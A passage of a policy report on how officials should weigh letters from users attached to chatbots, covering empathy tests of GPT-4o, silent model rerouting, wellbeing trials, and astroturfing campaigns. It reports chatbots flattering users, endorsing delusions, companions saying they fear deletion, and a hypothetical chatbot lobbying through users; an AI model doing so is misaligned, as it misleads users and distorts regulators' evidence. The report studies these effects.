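GPT-4o did especially badly early in the conversation with the 17-year-old. It averaged 3.6 for recognising the crisis at the second and third messages, whereas GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. That comparison comes from only five runs of one script. Users could not have reported this kind of failure, because a woman who found GPT-4o kind to her cannot know how it treated a teenager in danger.

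The Keemans had expected GPT-4o to score higher on empathy, so they were not looking for the result they got. But the test has serious weaknesses. The scoring software belongs to Keido Labs, which Michael Keeman founded, and nobody compared its scores with the judgements of human clinicians. Every model scored close to 9 for empathy, which left little room for any of them to score higher than the others. The Keemans also told all three models to be warm, which may have hidden differences in how they normally talk.

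Nor did the Keemans test quite the models that users were arguing about. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, whereas paying subscribers, who could still choose GPT-4o after August 2025, could compare it with the full-sized model. The Keemans used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for developers, and it knew nothing about the imagined users beyond the script. Many protesters had talked to theirs for months. (The Keemans included o4-mini only because of a configuration error.)

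Users may also have meant something different by "empathy" than the scoring software measured, which was whether replies recognised and validated a person's feelings. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes users who described losing "a friend of my heart" and "a companion". A new model could match GPT-4o on every reply and still not be the friend they lost, just as a kind new doctor is not the doctor who has known a patient for ten years.

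There is better evidence that newer models treat attached users differently, because OpenAI changed them on purpose. In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it had taught ChatGPT's default model to encourage real-world connection when a user seems emotionally reliant on it. In its example, a user says she prefers talking to AI over real people, and ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to the good things people give her, not to replace them. OpenAI estimated that the update cut replies that fell short of its standards in such conversations by about 80%. The update came two months after the first protests, so it cannot explain them. But an attached user who later complained that ChatGPT had begun to keep her at a distance was probably describing a real change.

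OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5, depending on the subject, and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI wrote the standard and picked the cases, so this is weak evidence that the new model was better overall, but it fits the Keemans' finding on crises. It also suggests why the two sides misunderstood each other, since a reply that sends a lonely person back to her friends may seem good to a clinician and cold to her.

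When a user says a chatbot "feels colder to me," the report is credible, but "it has lost its empathy" is a claim about the model that nobody has yet tested well.

### Whether ChatGPT switched models

The claim about switching was much more accurate. *Keep GPT-4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, a petition with 513 signatures, said, "The tag may say '4o,' but the engine running the reply is not." According to the petition, when its organisers asked OpenAI's support staff whether this was a bug, the staff replied that it was expected behaviour.

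OpenAI has confirmed several times that it moves some conversations to a different model. Nick Turley said in a September statement, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), that the system chose a model for each message separately and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. The company's October announcement mentions moving sensitive conversations that began with other models to "safer models". According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the system sends such conversations to a version of GPT-5 when the user has selected a non-reasoning model, such as GPT-4o.

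The petitioners were less accurate about the surrounding details. They wrote that OpenAI had made no public announcement, but its post of 2 September, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), had given signs of "acute distress" as an example of what would trigger a switch. As The Decoder pointed out, Turley then described a broader trigger: any conversation on "sensitive or emotional topics". A user who had read the post might still have been surprised when a sad but ordinary conversation triggered a switch.

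The complaint that OpenAI switched models "silently" was mostly fair. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that it was unclear when switches happened and that users could not turn them off. The petition's claim that switching was routine, "often after just one message", is harder to assess, since only OpenAI knows how many messages it rerouted. Subscribers also accused the company of moving them to inferior models. GPT-5 was worse for someone who wanted GPT-4o's tone, but the clinicians who compared the two would have disagreed that it was inferior.

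An official who had received the petition could have settled its main claim by asking OpenAI one question, without judging whether the signatories were too attached to a chatbot. The signatories had noticed the change in their own conversations, and OpenAI had the records.

### Whether the chatbot does them good

Users' claims that their chatbots benefit them are much harder to check. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of how attached users describe these benefits, used language models to sort 1,506 posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Members mostly described benefits, including less loneliness, support at any hour and better mental health, and few described harm. But the researchers could collect only the forum's top-ranked posts. Members are unlikely to vote a post about serious harm from an AI partner to the top, and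 people who were seriously harmed have probably left the forum.

Trials can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who uses what. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to type or talk to ChatGPT for four weeks, and to discuss personal or other subjects. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat, so lonely people may simply have chatted more.

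In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people either to chat daily with Replika or to play word games for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. That counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive, though 183 people are too few to rule out a small effect in either direction.

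*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* is the most useful trial for weighing users' statements that they want to keep a chatbot, because Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured wanting a chatbot separately from benefiting from it. They adjusted an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, professed feelings and claimed experiences of its own. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

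At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with warm versions felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the difference between warm and cold versions was zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations. Loneliness and social connection did not clearly differ either.

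A warm manner made people want the chatbot more without making them measurably better off. This fits the sceptical view that wanting a chatbot is poor evidence of benefiting from it.

Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they came to miss the chatbot more while liking it less. Warm versions added roughly 4 such people per 100 users compared with cold versions, so most of the 23% would probably have shown the same pattern with a cold version. The difference was about 9 per 100 between people who discussed emotional subjects with a warm version and people who discussed politics with a cold one.

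In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest, as a comparison group, for one day. They used software to block more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, so the average person in it ended up less lonely than about 54% of the comparison group. Two weeks later the gap was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and general wellbeing did not measurably change.

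Participants knew how long they had to stop using AI, so some may have reported feeling less lonely because they expected to. The sample is also a poor guide to attached users. About 84% of participants mainly used ChatGPT for productivity, and everyone had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer many attached users would refuse. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. At that rate, a group of 625 would include about one such user, or perhaps a few more because Zhao and colleagues recruited fairly heavy users.

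A trial that finds no average benefit can still be compatible with a large benefit for a few people. If a companion made 2% of users better off by a full standard deviation and did nothing for anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations, which Kirk and colleagues could not have detected. The people who benefited would be the most likely to stay, grow attached and write to a legislator. Their letters could then be accurate about their own lives even though most users did not benefit. But they would write the same letters if they had improved by chance and credited the chatbot, so the trials neither support nor rule out the claim that companions greatly help a few people.

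### Ratings and results

Attached users praise the chatbots they write about, but this praise may not be good evidence that the chatbots help them. Several experiments suggest that people often rate chatbots highly for other reasons.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. They instructed one copy to agree with users and support their views, another to stay neutral, and a third to challenge them. In one experiment, 500 people discussed a personal problem with all three, without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say its advice was the most useful.

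In a longer experiment, 1,364 people were assigned to discuss personal dilemmas with one of the three for three weeks, or to use none. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered group felt more understood by the AI, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. They did not feel better understood by other people. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others.

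A user couldn't notice a difference of 0.19 points in her own life, because she doesn't know how satisfied she would have been if she had used a neutral chatbot. Someone in the flattered group could truthfully tell an official that the AI understood her and that she felt better after every conversation, and still be wrong to infer that it was improving her relationships. This gives some reason to doubt the #keep4o movement's figure that 75% of users feel more connected to others because of GPT-4o, but it doesn't refute the figure, since the ordinary model probably flattered people less than the copy instructed to agree.

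The effects were also no stronger among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI, and ordinary people assigned a chatbot at random made similar mistakes within three weeks. An official should therefore not assume that attached users misjudge chatbots because they are unusually lonely or gullible.

Flattery can also hide errors. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested several versions of one OpenAI model. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, a version instructed to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary model and 9% for the most flattering version. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one version. They trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary model and rated it lowest for respect, at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering. Another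 198 people used the versions to improve their emails, and the emails were equally good whichever version they had.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in separate tests, so participants may not have seen the errors. The accurate version may also have sounded blunter. But the result offers another explanation for the complaint that newer models lack empathy. The researchers had told the accurate version to stay respectful, and people still found it less respectful, apparently because of how it disagreed or because it disagreed at all.

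Real users also seem to approve of some conversations that put them at risk. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that might lead a user to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not really her own, or act against her values. Severe cases of each kind were rare, occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

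The same researchers found about 50 cases where users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them, often to partners or relatives, and many soon regretted it. In about 50 others, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or similar delusions that Claude had endorsed, and most went on believing them. A man whose girlfriend blocks him over a message Claude wrote learns that something went wrong, but a man who wrongly believes that the police are watching him doesn't know he was misled, so he may sincerely praise the chatbot that helped convince him.

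### A witness who can ask the product

Like vapers, chatbot users can misjudge what a product has done for them, but a chatbot can also influence their testimony. A user can ask her companion whether it has helped her, whether a new bill is fair, and whether it minds being shut down, and then ask it to draft her letter.

A chatbot's answers may add very little evidence. Naveed and Fain found that the ordinary model agreed 72% to 80% of the time with opinions users had stated, on tests where a model that ignored those opinions would average about 50%. Suppose a chatbot answers yes to "You've really helped me, haven't you?" for 95% of the people it has helped and 90% of those it has not. The likelihood ratio of a yes is about 1.06, so a user who gets that answer learns almost nothing from it. But it may feel to her like a second opinion from someone who knows her well, so she may write with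 more confidence.

Some companions also give users a reason to protect them. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it. He wrote, "She tells me she will be alone." They also cite reports of users who felt guilty about deleting a companion, and of companions that described themselves as hurt or afraid of being deleted. Much of their paper is speculative, as they make clear, but the man's post shows how a user can come to repeat a product's words as a reason for keeping it.

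The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that such effects can be general. After four weeks, people who had used a warm version scored about 5 points higher out of 100 on belief that AI systems really are conscious than people who had used a cold one. A single conversation had no such effect. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious, but an official who reads testimony that closing a service would kill a chatbot should consider that the service may have encouraged this belief.

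People do not accept everything a chatbot tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, but also one in which they seldom adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. Nobody seems to have tested how much chatbots shape what their users tell regulators. They could do so without the company intending it, since a model that learns to please people will tend to agree with those who praise it. Companies might also use chatbots to persuade users deliberately.

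Unlike vapes, chatbots keep a record. If a user discussed a bill with her companion before submitting testimony, the conversation is probably still in her chat history, and an official could ask to see it.

### Which claims hold up

Attached users are most reliable about what happened in their own conversations. They noticed the rerouting, and trials confirm that warm chatbots leave people feeling better right after a chat. They are less reliable about how much they use a chatbot, as gamblers were about their losses. At the follow-up in Zhao and colleagues' study, people who had stopped for two weeks said they were using AI much less than the comparison group. Among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the gap in time spent was about a quarter as large and could easily have been due to chance. Some may have cut back on other assistants instead, which those records wouldn't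 show.

Complaints about fairness were mostly accurate in the one case that can be checked against OpenAI's documents, although the petitioners exaggerated how secretive the company had been. The exaggeration would do little harm if an official checked the dates.

Users report their preferences accurately, but those preferences can change. The engagement gap between warm and cold chatbots shrank by more than half within a month, so a user who writes to a regulator after her first week may feel differently by the time a rule takes effect. Her preferences are also poor evidence of what is good for her, since a warm manner made users want the chatbot more without increasing the benefit to them.

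**Causal claims** were the least accurate. The trials found no lasting gain in wellbeing from a warm or flattering chatbot, and people gave high ratings to chatbots that did them no measurable good. Officials should therefore give these claims almost no weight unless the user has better evidence, such as a change that other people noticed or that came and went with her access to the chatbot.

Attached users' **forecasts** remain largely untested. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues grew sadder about their conversations ending in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access, and 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. This makes "I will be upset if you take it away" believable, but it doesn't show whether an attached user would relapse. The people who gave up AI for two weeks were, if anything, slightly less lonely afterwards, but they had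 agreed to do it for $40 a week, and the woman who wrote about her sleep almost certainly would not accept that offer.

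## Astroturfing, company campaigns and AI-written comments

Before officials can judge whether the woman who wrote about her sleep is right, they have to know that she exists and meant to send the letter. Astroturfing is a campaign that looks like spontaneous public opinion while its organiser or funder stays hidden. Some campaigns invent the letter writers, and others put real people's names on letters they never saw. These letters can look the same as letters from real customers, whether a company prompted the customers to write or they organised on their own.

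| Who is behind the letter | What an official can learn from it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An invented person | Nothing about users | One student's 7.7 million comments on net neutrality |
| A real person who never agreed to it | Nothing about that person | Comments for which the broadband industry paid |
| A real customer whom a company prompted | What she wants, and perhaps what happened to her | Payday borrowers and TikTok users |
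| A real user acting with other users | The same, with less doubt about who chose the words | The #Keep4o protesters |

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all content equally, without blocking it, slowing it down or charging extra to speed it up. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal its net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

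A 19-year-old college student in California used automated software and made-up identities to send about 7.7 million fake comments supporting net neutrality, according to The Daily Beast. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million fake comments on the same side, many of which gave mailing addresses outside the United States.

Most of the fake comments supporting the repeal had a sponsor. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each. Internal documents showed that the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

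The campaign hired marketing firms to find supporters. According to Law & Crime, their main method was to offer people rewards, such as discounted children's films or free trials of "male enhancement" products, for their personal details and to show them an appeal to join the campaign at the same time. The firms were supposed to send comments only for people who agreed. Instead they copied names and addresses they already held, and one used details from a data breach. One comment carried the name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier.

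The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud, although she criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role. A sponsor that pays for real supporters can therefore receive fake ones and truthfully say it did not order them. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, and three more later paid $615,000, according to Fox Business' *'Secret campaign' used thousands of New Yorkers' identities without consent*. Together, these sums exceed the cost of the campaign, but the sponsor paid none of them.

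Suppose an official had suspected only the industry and thrown out its 8.5 million fake comments. Of the roughly 13.5 million left, most would have supported net neutrality, and about two-thirds would still have been fake. An official who looks for fakes only among the comments she disagrees with can be more misled than one who doesn't look for fakes at all.

### Payday lenders and their borrowers' letters

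A payday loan is a small loan due in full on the borrower's next payday. Many borrowers cannot repay it, so they take out another. In June 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator of consumer lending, proposed requiring lenders to check whether borrowers could afford to repay.

Lenders responded by getting their customers to write. *Payday lenders get thousands of borrowers to complain to government about rules* (Koff, 2016) reports that when borrowers phoned or came into a shop, staff told them their access to credit was under threat. Many wrote a note by hand, and the lender sent it to Washington. By late August one company, Axcess Financial, had forwarded at least 830. "These loans are life savers!!" wrote a borrower in Arizona. A woman in Iowa wrote that without the loans she couldn't pay for her medicine when it ran out.

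Some payday lenders did more than give borrowers a pen to write letters. Dave Dayen's Vice article *How Predatory Payday Lenders Plot to Fight Government*, which a House committee placed in its record in 2019, reported that a lawyer had promised lenders "a team of three full-time writers". Dayen found no sign that anyone had encouraged lenders to make a letter a condition of a loan, though he thought some might have come close. In Arizona, state lawmakers had received boxes of letters from borrowers supporting a payday lending bill. When contacted, many of the borrowers said they had not known what they were signing.

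David Rothstein, a former housing advocate, pointed out that the lenders were providing the pen, the paper and the cash for the loan. An executive at one lender, Advance Financial, called the suggestion of pressure "ridiculous". Rothstein has a point even if nobody threatened a borrower. A person waiting at a counter for money will probably sign whatever the clerk offers, whether or not she cares about the rule, so her signature is very weak evidence that she does (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). A note about her medicine is better evidence, because the clerk is unlikely to have made that up.

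The lenders also had a fair argument. People who live payday to payday rarely write to federal agencies, and an executive at Advance America said their perspective was too often left out. Without the lenders' prompting, the Bureau would have heard mostly from consumer groups and from borrowers angry enough to complain. But prompting can correct one kind of self-selection while creating another, since lenders had no reason to ask customers who were furious about the fees to comment.

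Both kinds of selection appear in the Bureau's own files. Its website invited people to tell their stories, and some lenders encouraged customers to do so. A trade group obtained 12,546 of the stories, and 12,308 (98%) were positive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Payday lenders tout overwhelmingly positive feedback*. In 2016 the Bureau also handled about 4,400 complaints about payday loans. Up to 12 million people borrow each year, so neither figure is much evidence of how the typical borrower fared.

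HuffPost reported that Allied Progress, a group that campaigned against the lenders, found more than 220 comments that shared sentences. Forty-nine of them used the same two sentences to describe avoiding a bounced cheque and paying the power bill on time. People can honestly sign the same opinion, but forty-nine people are very unlikely to have had the same experience and described it in the same words. An official should count those stories as roughly one story by an unknown author.

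The Bureau received more than 1.4 million comments and responded to them in its final rule, according to GAO's *Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection* (2017). In the rule, it acknowledged many positive accounts from people who had used the loans to cope with shortfalls or emergencies, and a smaller but significant number of negative ones, according to CFPB's *Payday, Vehicle Title, and Certain High-Cost Installment Loans* (2019). It still adopted the requirement in October 2017. This was a reasonable way to treat the letters. They showed that the loans had helped many people, but however many there were, they could not resolve the Bureau's concern about repeat borrowing. A study of loans over ten months had found that borrowers rolled over or re-borrowed more than 80% of them.

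The borrowers' main fear had some basis, even though the lenders had suggested it to them. Critics of the industry said credit would stay available on better terms, as it had in Colorado, where a $300 loan cost $182 over five months, compared with $680 in Ohio. But the Bureau expected the rule to cut lending by 62% to 68%. Much of the lost lending would have been the repeat borrowing it wanted to stop, though it also expected some people to find it harder to get a first loan. The Bureau dropped the requirement in 2020, before any lender had to comply, so nobody found out who was right.

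When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau consulted on dropping the underwriting requirements in its payday lending rule, it received about 197,000 comments. More than 150,000 broadly favoured payday lending or opposed regulation, and about 31,000 took the opposite view, a ratio of nearly five to one. Among the individual comments that addressed the proposal itself, the split was only about 29,000 to 25,000. The Bureau said a rough count might give some insight into public interest and borrowers' experiences, but that it had to decide on the facts and the law (Federal Register, 2020).

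A consumer group pointed out that many of those comments shared wording, stories and even typing errors, and suggested that real borrowers had not written them. The Bureau replied that the group had not supported this inference. The Bureau was right that shared text doesn't prove the senders were invented, since a real borrower can copy a template, but it could have contacted a sample of them to check. Consumer groups, including Allied Progress, used templates too. *Liberal Group Floods Public Comments Board to Stop Payday Lending Rule Change*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, reports that they got more than 19,000 prewritten comments into the same consultation.

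### TikTok's calls to Congress

Payday lenders had to wait for customers to phone or walk in, but an app can reach all its users at once. On 7 March 2024 TikTok sent users a notification and a message that read "Stop a TikTok shutdown", with a link to phone their representatives from inside the app. The campaign produced hundreds and possibly thousands of calls, according to Fortune (2024). Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam* relays a journalist's account that he could dismiss the message only by pressing the call button or restarting the app, though TikTok said users could close it. Uber, Facebook, Google and Netflix had also used their apps to ask customers for political help.

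The bill would have required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app within 165 days. According to the House China Select Committee's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Issue Statement on TikTok's Intimidation Campaign* (2024), its sponsors complained that the message misrepresented the bill as a "ban". Lawmakers also asked the Federal Trade Commission to examine whether TikTok had deceived users and broken children's privacy law, since the message had reportedly reached children.

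Callers had no way of knowing whether ByteDance would sell, so they couldn't tell whether "shutdown" was a fair word. The calls were good evidence that some people would hate to lose TikTok, but little evidence of what they thought of the bill, because someone who dreads a shutdown may not mind a new owner. If a chatbot company told its users that a bill requiring a reminder every two hours would "take away your companion", their letters would have the same weakness.

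The committee voted 50–0 for the bill that afternoon, which Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) presented as a sign of members' anger. The calls may have strengthened some members' support, but the bill already had sponsors from both parties, so it might well have passed unanimously without the calls.

### AI and the Southern California air rules

In June 2025 the board of the air pollution agency for Greater Los Angeles voted on rules to discourage gas heating. Manufacturers, distributors and installers would have paid fees starting at $100 for each new gas furnace and $50 for each gas water heater. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The agency usually gets a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing these rules, and the board rejected them by 7 votes to 5.

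The Los Angeles Times found from public records that the comments came through CiviClick, a Washington company that sells an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Government Technology also published the investigation, under the title *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not say who had paid for it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, which is a reason to ask who paid but does not show that the utility did.

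The agency's cybersecurity staff contacted a small number of the people named on the comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% would mean 3,000 comments submitted without the named person's consent.

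The headline's reference to "AI-generated comments" goes further than the evidence. CiviClick advertises AI tools that help write customised letters, but reporters could not establish how this campaign had used them. The company's chief executive said it had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If 4% of them had agreed to send a message, that would account for all 20,000 without any fraud. The three denials make that explanation unlikely to be complete, and they would be just as serious if a person had written the letters.

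It is also unclear whether the comments decided the vote. Agency insiders thought they almost certainly influenced it, but a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge such rules in court, and Klink said almost 40 local governments opposed them. Environmental and health advocates have since asked state and local officials to investigate the comments, according to Canary Media.

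The Sierra Club, an environmental group, told the Times that a campaign in North Carolina had also used CiviClick, to support a gas pipeline, and that another in the San Francisco Bay Area was using a rival platform, Speak4, to send comments on air rules. California requires automated accounts to disclose that they are bots when they try to influence people politically, but the law does not mention AI and probably does not cover a letter that software drafts and a person sends.

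### Whether a chatbot could lobby through its users

TikTok's message reached so many people at once that Congress knew about it within hours. A chatbot company could instead appeal to each user in different words, in a private conversation. It could do this openly, or have the chatbot work the company's view of a bill into conversations about other things.

Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is relevant here because giving money, like writing to an official, takes more than a change of mind.

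A company can fill a consultation with replies just by getting users who already agree with it to write. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users sent a letter, officials would receive 80,000, nearly three times as many replies as the British government accepted in its consultation on youth vaping. Even if all the letters were sincere, officials would learn nothing from them about the other 99.99% of users.

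Hackenburg and colleagues showed what chatbots can do when researchers instruct them to persuade, but their results are not evidence that any AI company has used a chatbot to lobby through its users. Evidence of such lobbying would be an instruction to the model to discuss a bill, or chat logs in which the chatbot brought up the bill before the user did. An official could run a rough test by opening several new accounts, mentioning the bill in passing and comparing the answers with those of a rival's chatbot. The test would miss a chatbot that behaved differently with people who had used it for a year.

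### How officials detect fakes, and what they miss

The simplest check is to look for repeated text, which is how Allied Progress found the 49 identical payday stories. This works badly against AI, which can write 20,000 letters that make the same point in different words. Delivery records can reveal a crude campaign, as they did in the British consultation on youth vaping, but a campaign can avoid this kind of detection by sending its letters slowly or through real people's own email accounts.

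The most direct test is to ask the people named on the letters whether they wrote them. If one letter in ten is fake, a random sample of 30 senders will include at least one fake about 96% of the time. Estimating the share of fakes takes a larger sample, and 100 answers would give a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points. But most people ignore an unexpected email from an agency, and those who never wrote may be more likely to reply because they are alarmed, or less likely because they take it for spam. A forger who invented the person may also control the email address and can answer yes.

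None of these checks reveals who paid. A borrower who wrote her note at a payday lender's counter would truthfully confirm that she had sent it. New York's attorney general learned who had funded the net neutrality comments only by obtaining internal documents, and she published her findings more than three years after the FCC voted for repeal. An agency that takes comments for two months usually has neither the legal powers nor the time for such an investigation.

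Software that tries to recognise AI-written text can wrongly flag many comments that people wrote. Suppose that AI drafted 2,000 of 10,000 comments, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. An agency that deleted every flagged comment would remove 1,800 that AI had written and 400 that people had written themselves.

Even a perfect detector would show only whether software wrote a comment, when regulators need to know whether the sender meant it. The woman who wrote about her sleep might have asked her companion to tidy up her spelling. Someone who is dyslexic or writing in a second language may depend on such help. People who talk to a chatbot every day are probably more likely than most to draft a letter with one, so a ban on AI-written comments would exclude attached users disproportionately, while trade associations could still pay lawyers to write theirs.

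Sincere people who use templates face a similar risk. A prewritten letter can show what a user wants but not what happened to her, as with a reply from Philip Morris's writing tool. An official who needs her story can ask her for details the template's author could not have known, such as when she began talking to her companion and how she spent her evenings before that.

The harm from mistaking a forged letter for a real one depends on what the letter contains. An official can safely accept a forger's sound objection to the wording of a draft rule. But if the forger describes a suicide that a chatbot prevented, she may give weight to something that never happened. Agencies with little money for checking should therefore spend it on letters whose claims they would otherwise have to take on trust.

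## Correcting for each bias, with a worked example

A submission can be doubtful even when it is genuine. Two #Keep4o members prepared a survey for the justice departments of California and Delaware, and as far as anyone can tell, the responses came from real users who meant what they wrote. But nearly all of those users wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, so an official reading the survey has to ask how much of each result reflects the chatbot and how much reflects who answered.

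### How the authors found their respondents

For the *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (2025), Duchesne and Xu posted a questionnaire on 4 December 2025 under the #keep4o hashtag and on r/chatgptcomplaints, a Reddit forum for people unhappy with ChatGPT. Within about ten days, 659 people replied. They removed 14 who failed questions designed to catch careless answers or people who had never used the models, leaving 645. In February 2026, days after OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, they emailed more questions to disabled respondents who used the model as an aid. Of those emailed, 110 (half) answered.

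The two campaigners who ran the survey were more open than most. They published their questions and analysis code, offered the data to researchers, and stated at the start that both belong to the movement and use GPT-4o as an aid. They asked readers to check the work for bias and warned against applying the results to ordinary ChatGPT users. They also listed faults in their questions. For example, autistic users who said GPT-4o served as a "cognitive bridge" could choose only "significantly" or "essentially", with no milder option.

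Attention checks screen out bots and people who click at random, but not sincere people who saw the survey only because they were upset enough to follow a protest hashtag. The invitation also told people that their answers would support "evidence-based advocacy", so they knew which answers would help the campaign.

Groups that cite the survey's numbers have left out its warnings. The #keep4o movement's press release cites the survey with 604 respondents. The #Keep4o Community's case file cites it with 645, calls it "academic", and repeats its two most striking claims without the caveats. An official who received the survey, the press release and the case file would have only one survey.

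### Why the 95% figure is too high

The first of those claims is that about 95% of disabled users who looked for a replacement for GPT-4o found nothing adequate. The figure comes from a group of 244 people with a disability or health condition who were still using GPT-4o. About 220 of them had tried other models, and only 12 of those had found one that met their needs.

Those 220 people were still choosing GPT-4o four months after GPT-5 became the default. People who had found a good replacement would probably have stopped using GPT-4o by then, so the group probably underrepresents them.

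Duchesne and Xu also heard from people who had left ChatGPT, and these people had done much better. Of the 47 who had used GPT-4o mainly for accessibility, 34% had found a suitable alternative, as had 49% of the 78 others. But these former users still followed a protest hashtag or a complaints forum, so the sample mostly leaves out people who switched happily and forgot about GPT-4o.

An official can use a short formula to correct for people who don't answer a survey. Suppose 1,000 disabled users tried to replace GPT-4o and 500 succeeded. If 38% of those who failed and 2% of those who succeeded answer the survey, it will receive 190 replies from people who failed and 10 from people who succeeded. The survey would then put the share who found no replacement at 95%, although the true figure is 50%.

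In this example, people who failed were 19 times as likely to reply as people who succeeded. Call that number *k*. The formula is:

true odds = observed odds ÷ *k*

A share of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Dividing by different values of *k* gives very different results:

| If people with no replacement were *k* times as likely to reply | True odds | True share with no replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no self-selection) | 19 to 1 | 95% |
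| 10 | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| 19 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.38 to 1 | 28% |

A *k* of 20 can result from two smaller biases multiplied together. If people without a replacement were five times as likely to see the survey, and four times as likely to answer once they had seen it, *k* would be 20.

The result also depends heavily on the 12 people who had found a replacement. Because there are so few of them, chance alone could put the share without a replacement anywhere from about 91% to 97%. At a *k* of 10, the corrected share would range from roughly 49% to 75%.

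The formula cannot correct a unanimous result, because no value of *k* reduces 100%. In the February follow-up, all 80 people who had tried GPT-5.2 said it did not meet their needs. A sample of 80 might miss dissenters by chance if they made up no more than about 4% of the population, so an official could correct 96% instead. With a *k* of 50, that gives about a third.

Even at the lowest figure in the table, more than a quarter of these users have no replacement. The corrected figures still support the claim that many users could not switch, but not the claim that almost nobody could.

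### How a regulator could estimate *k*

A regulator can't estimate *k* from the survey alone, because the survey has no data on the people who didn't answer. The best way to estimate it is to ask a random sample the same question. A regulator could ask OpenAI to send a few questions to randomly chosen accounts that had used GPT-4o every week in July 2025, including accounts that have since closed. Suppose 400 disabled users who had looked for a replacement replied, and 60% had found none. The odds of having found none are then 1.5 to 1, so *k* is 19 divided by 1.5, or about 13. Allowing for chance in a sample of that size, *k* could be anywhere from 10 to 16.

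A regulator with a random sample no longer needs the formula for that question. The estimate of *k* is useful for the next survey the same community sends in, if the question is similar. *k* varies between questions because people who are angry about a lost model may be no keener than others to report which features they used.

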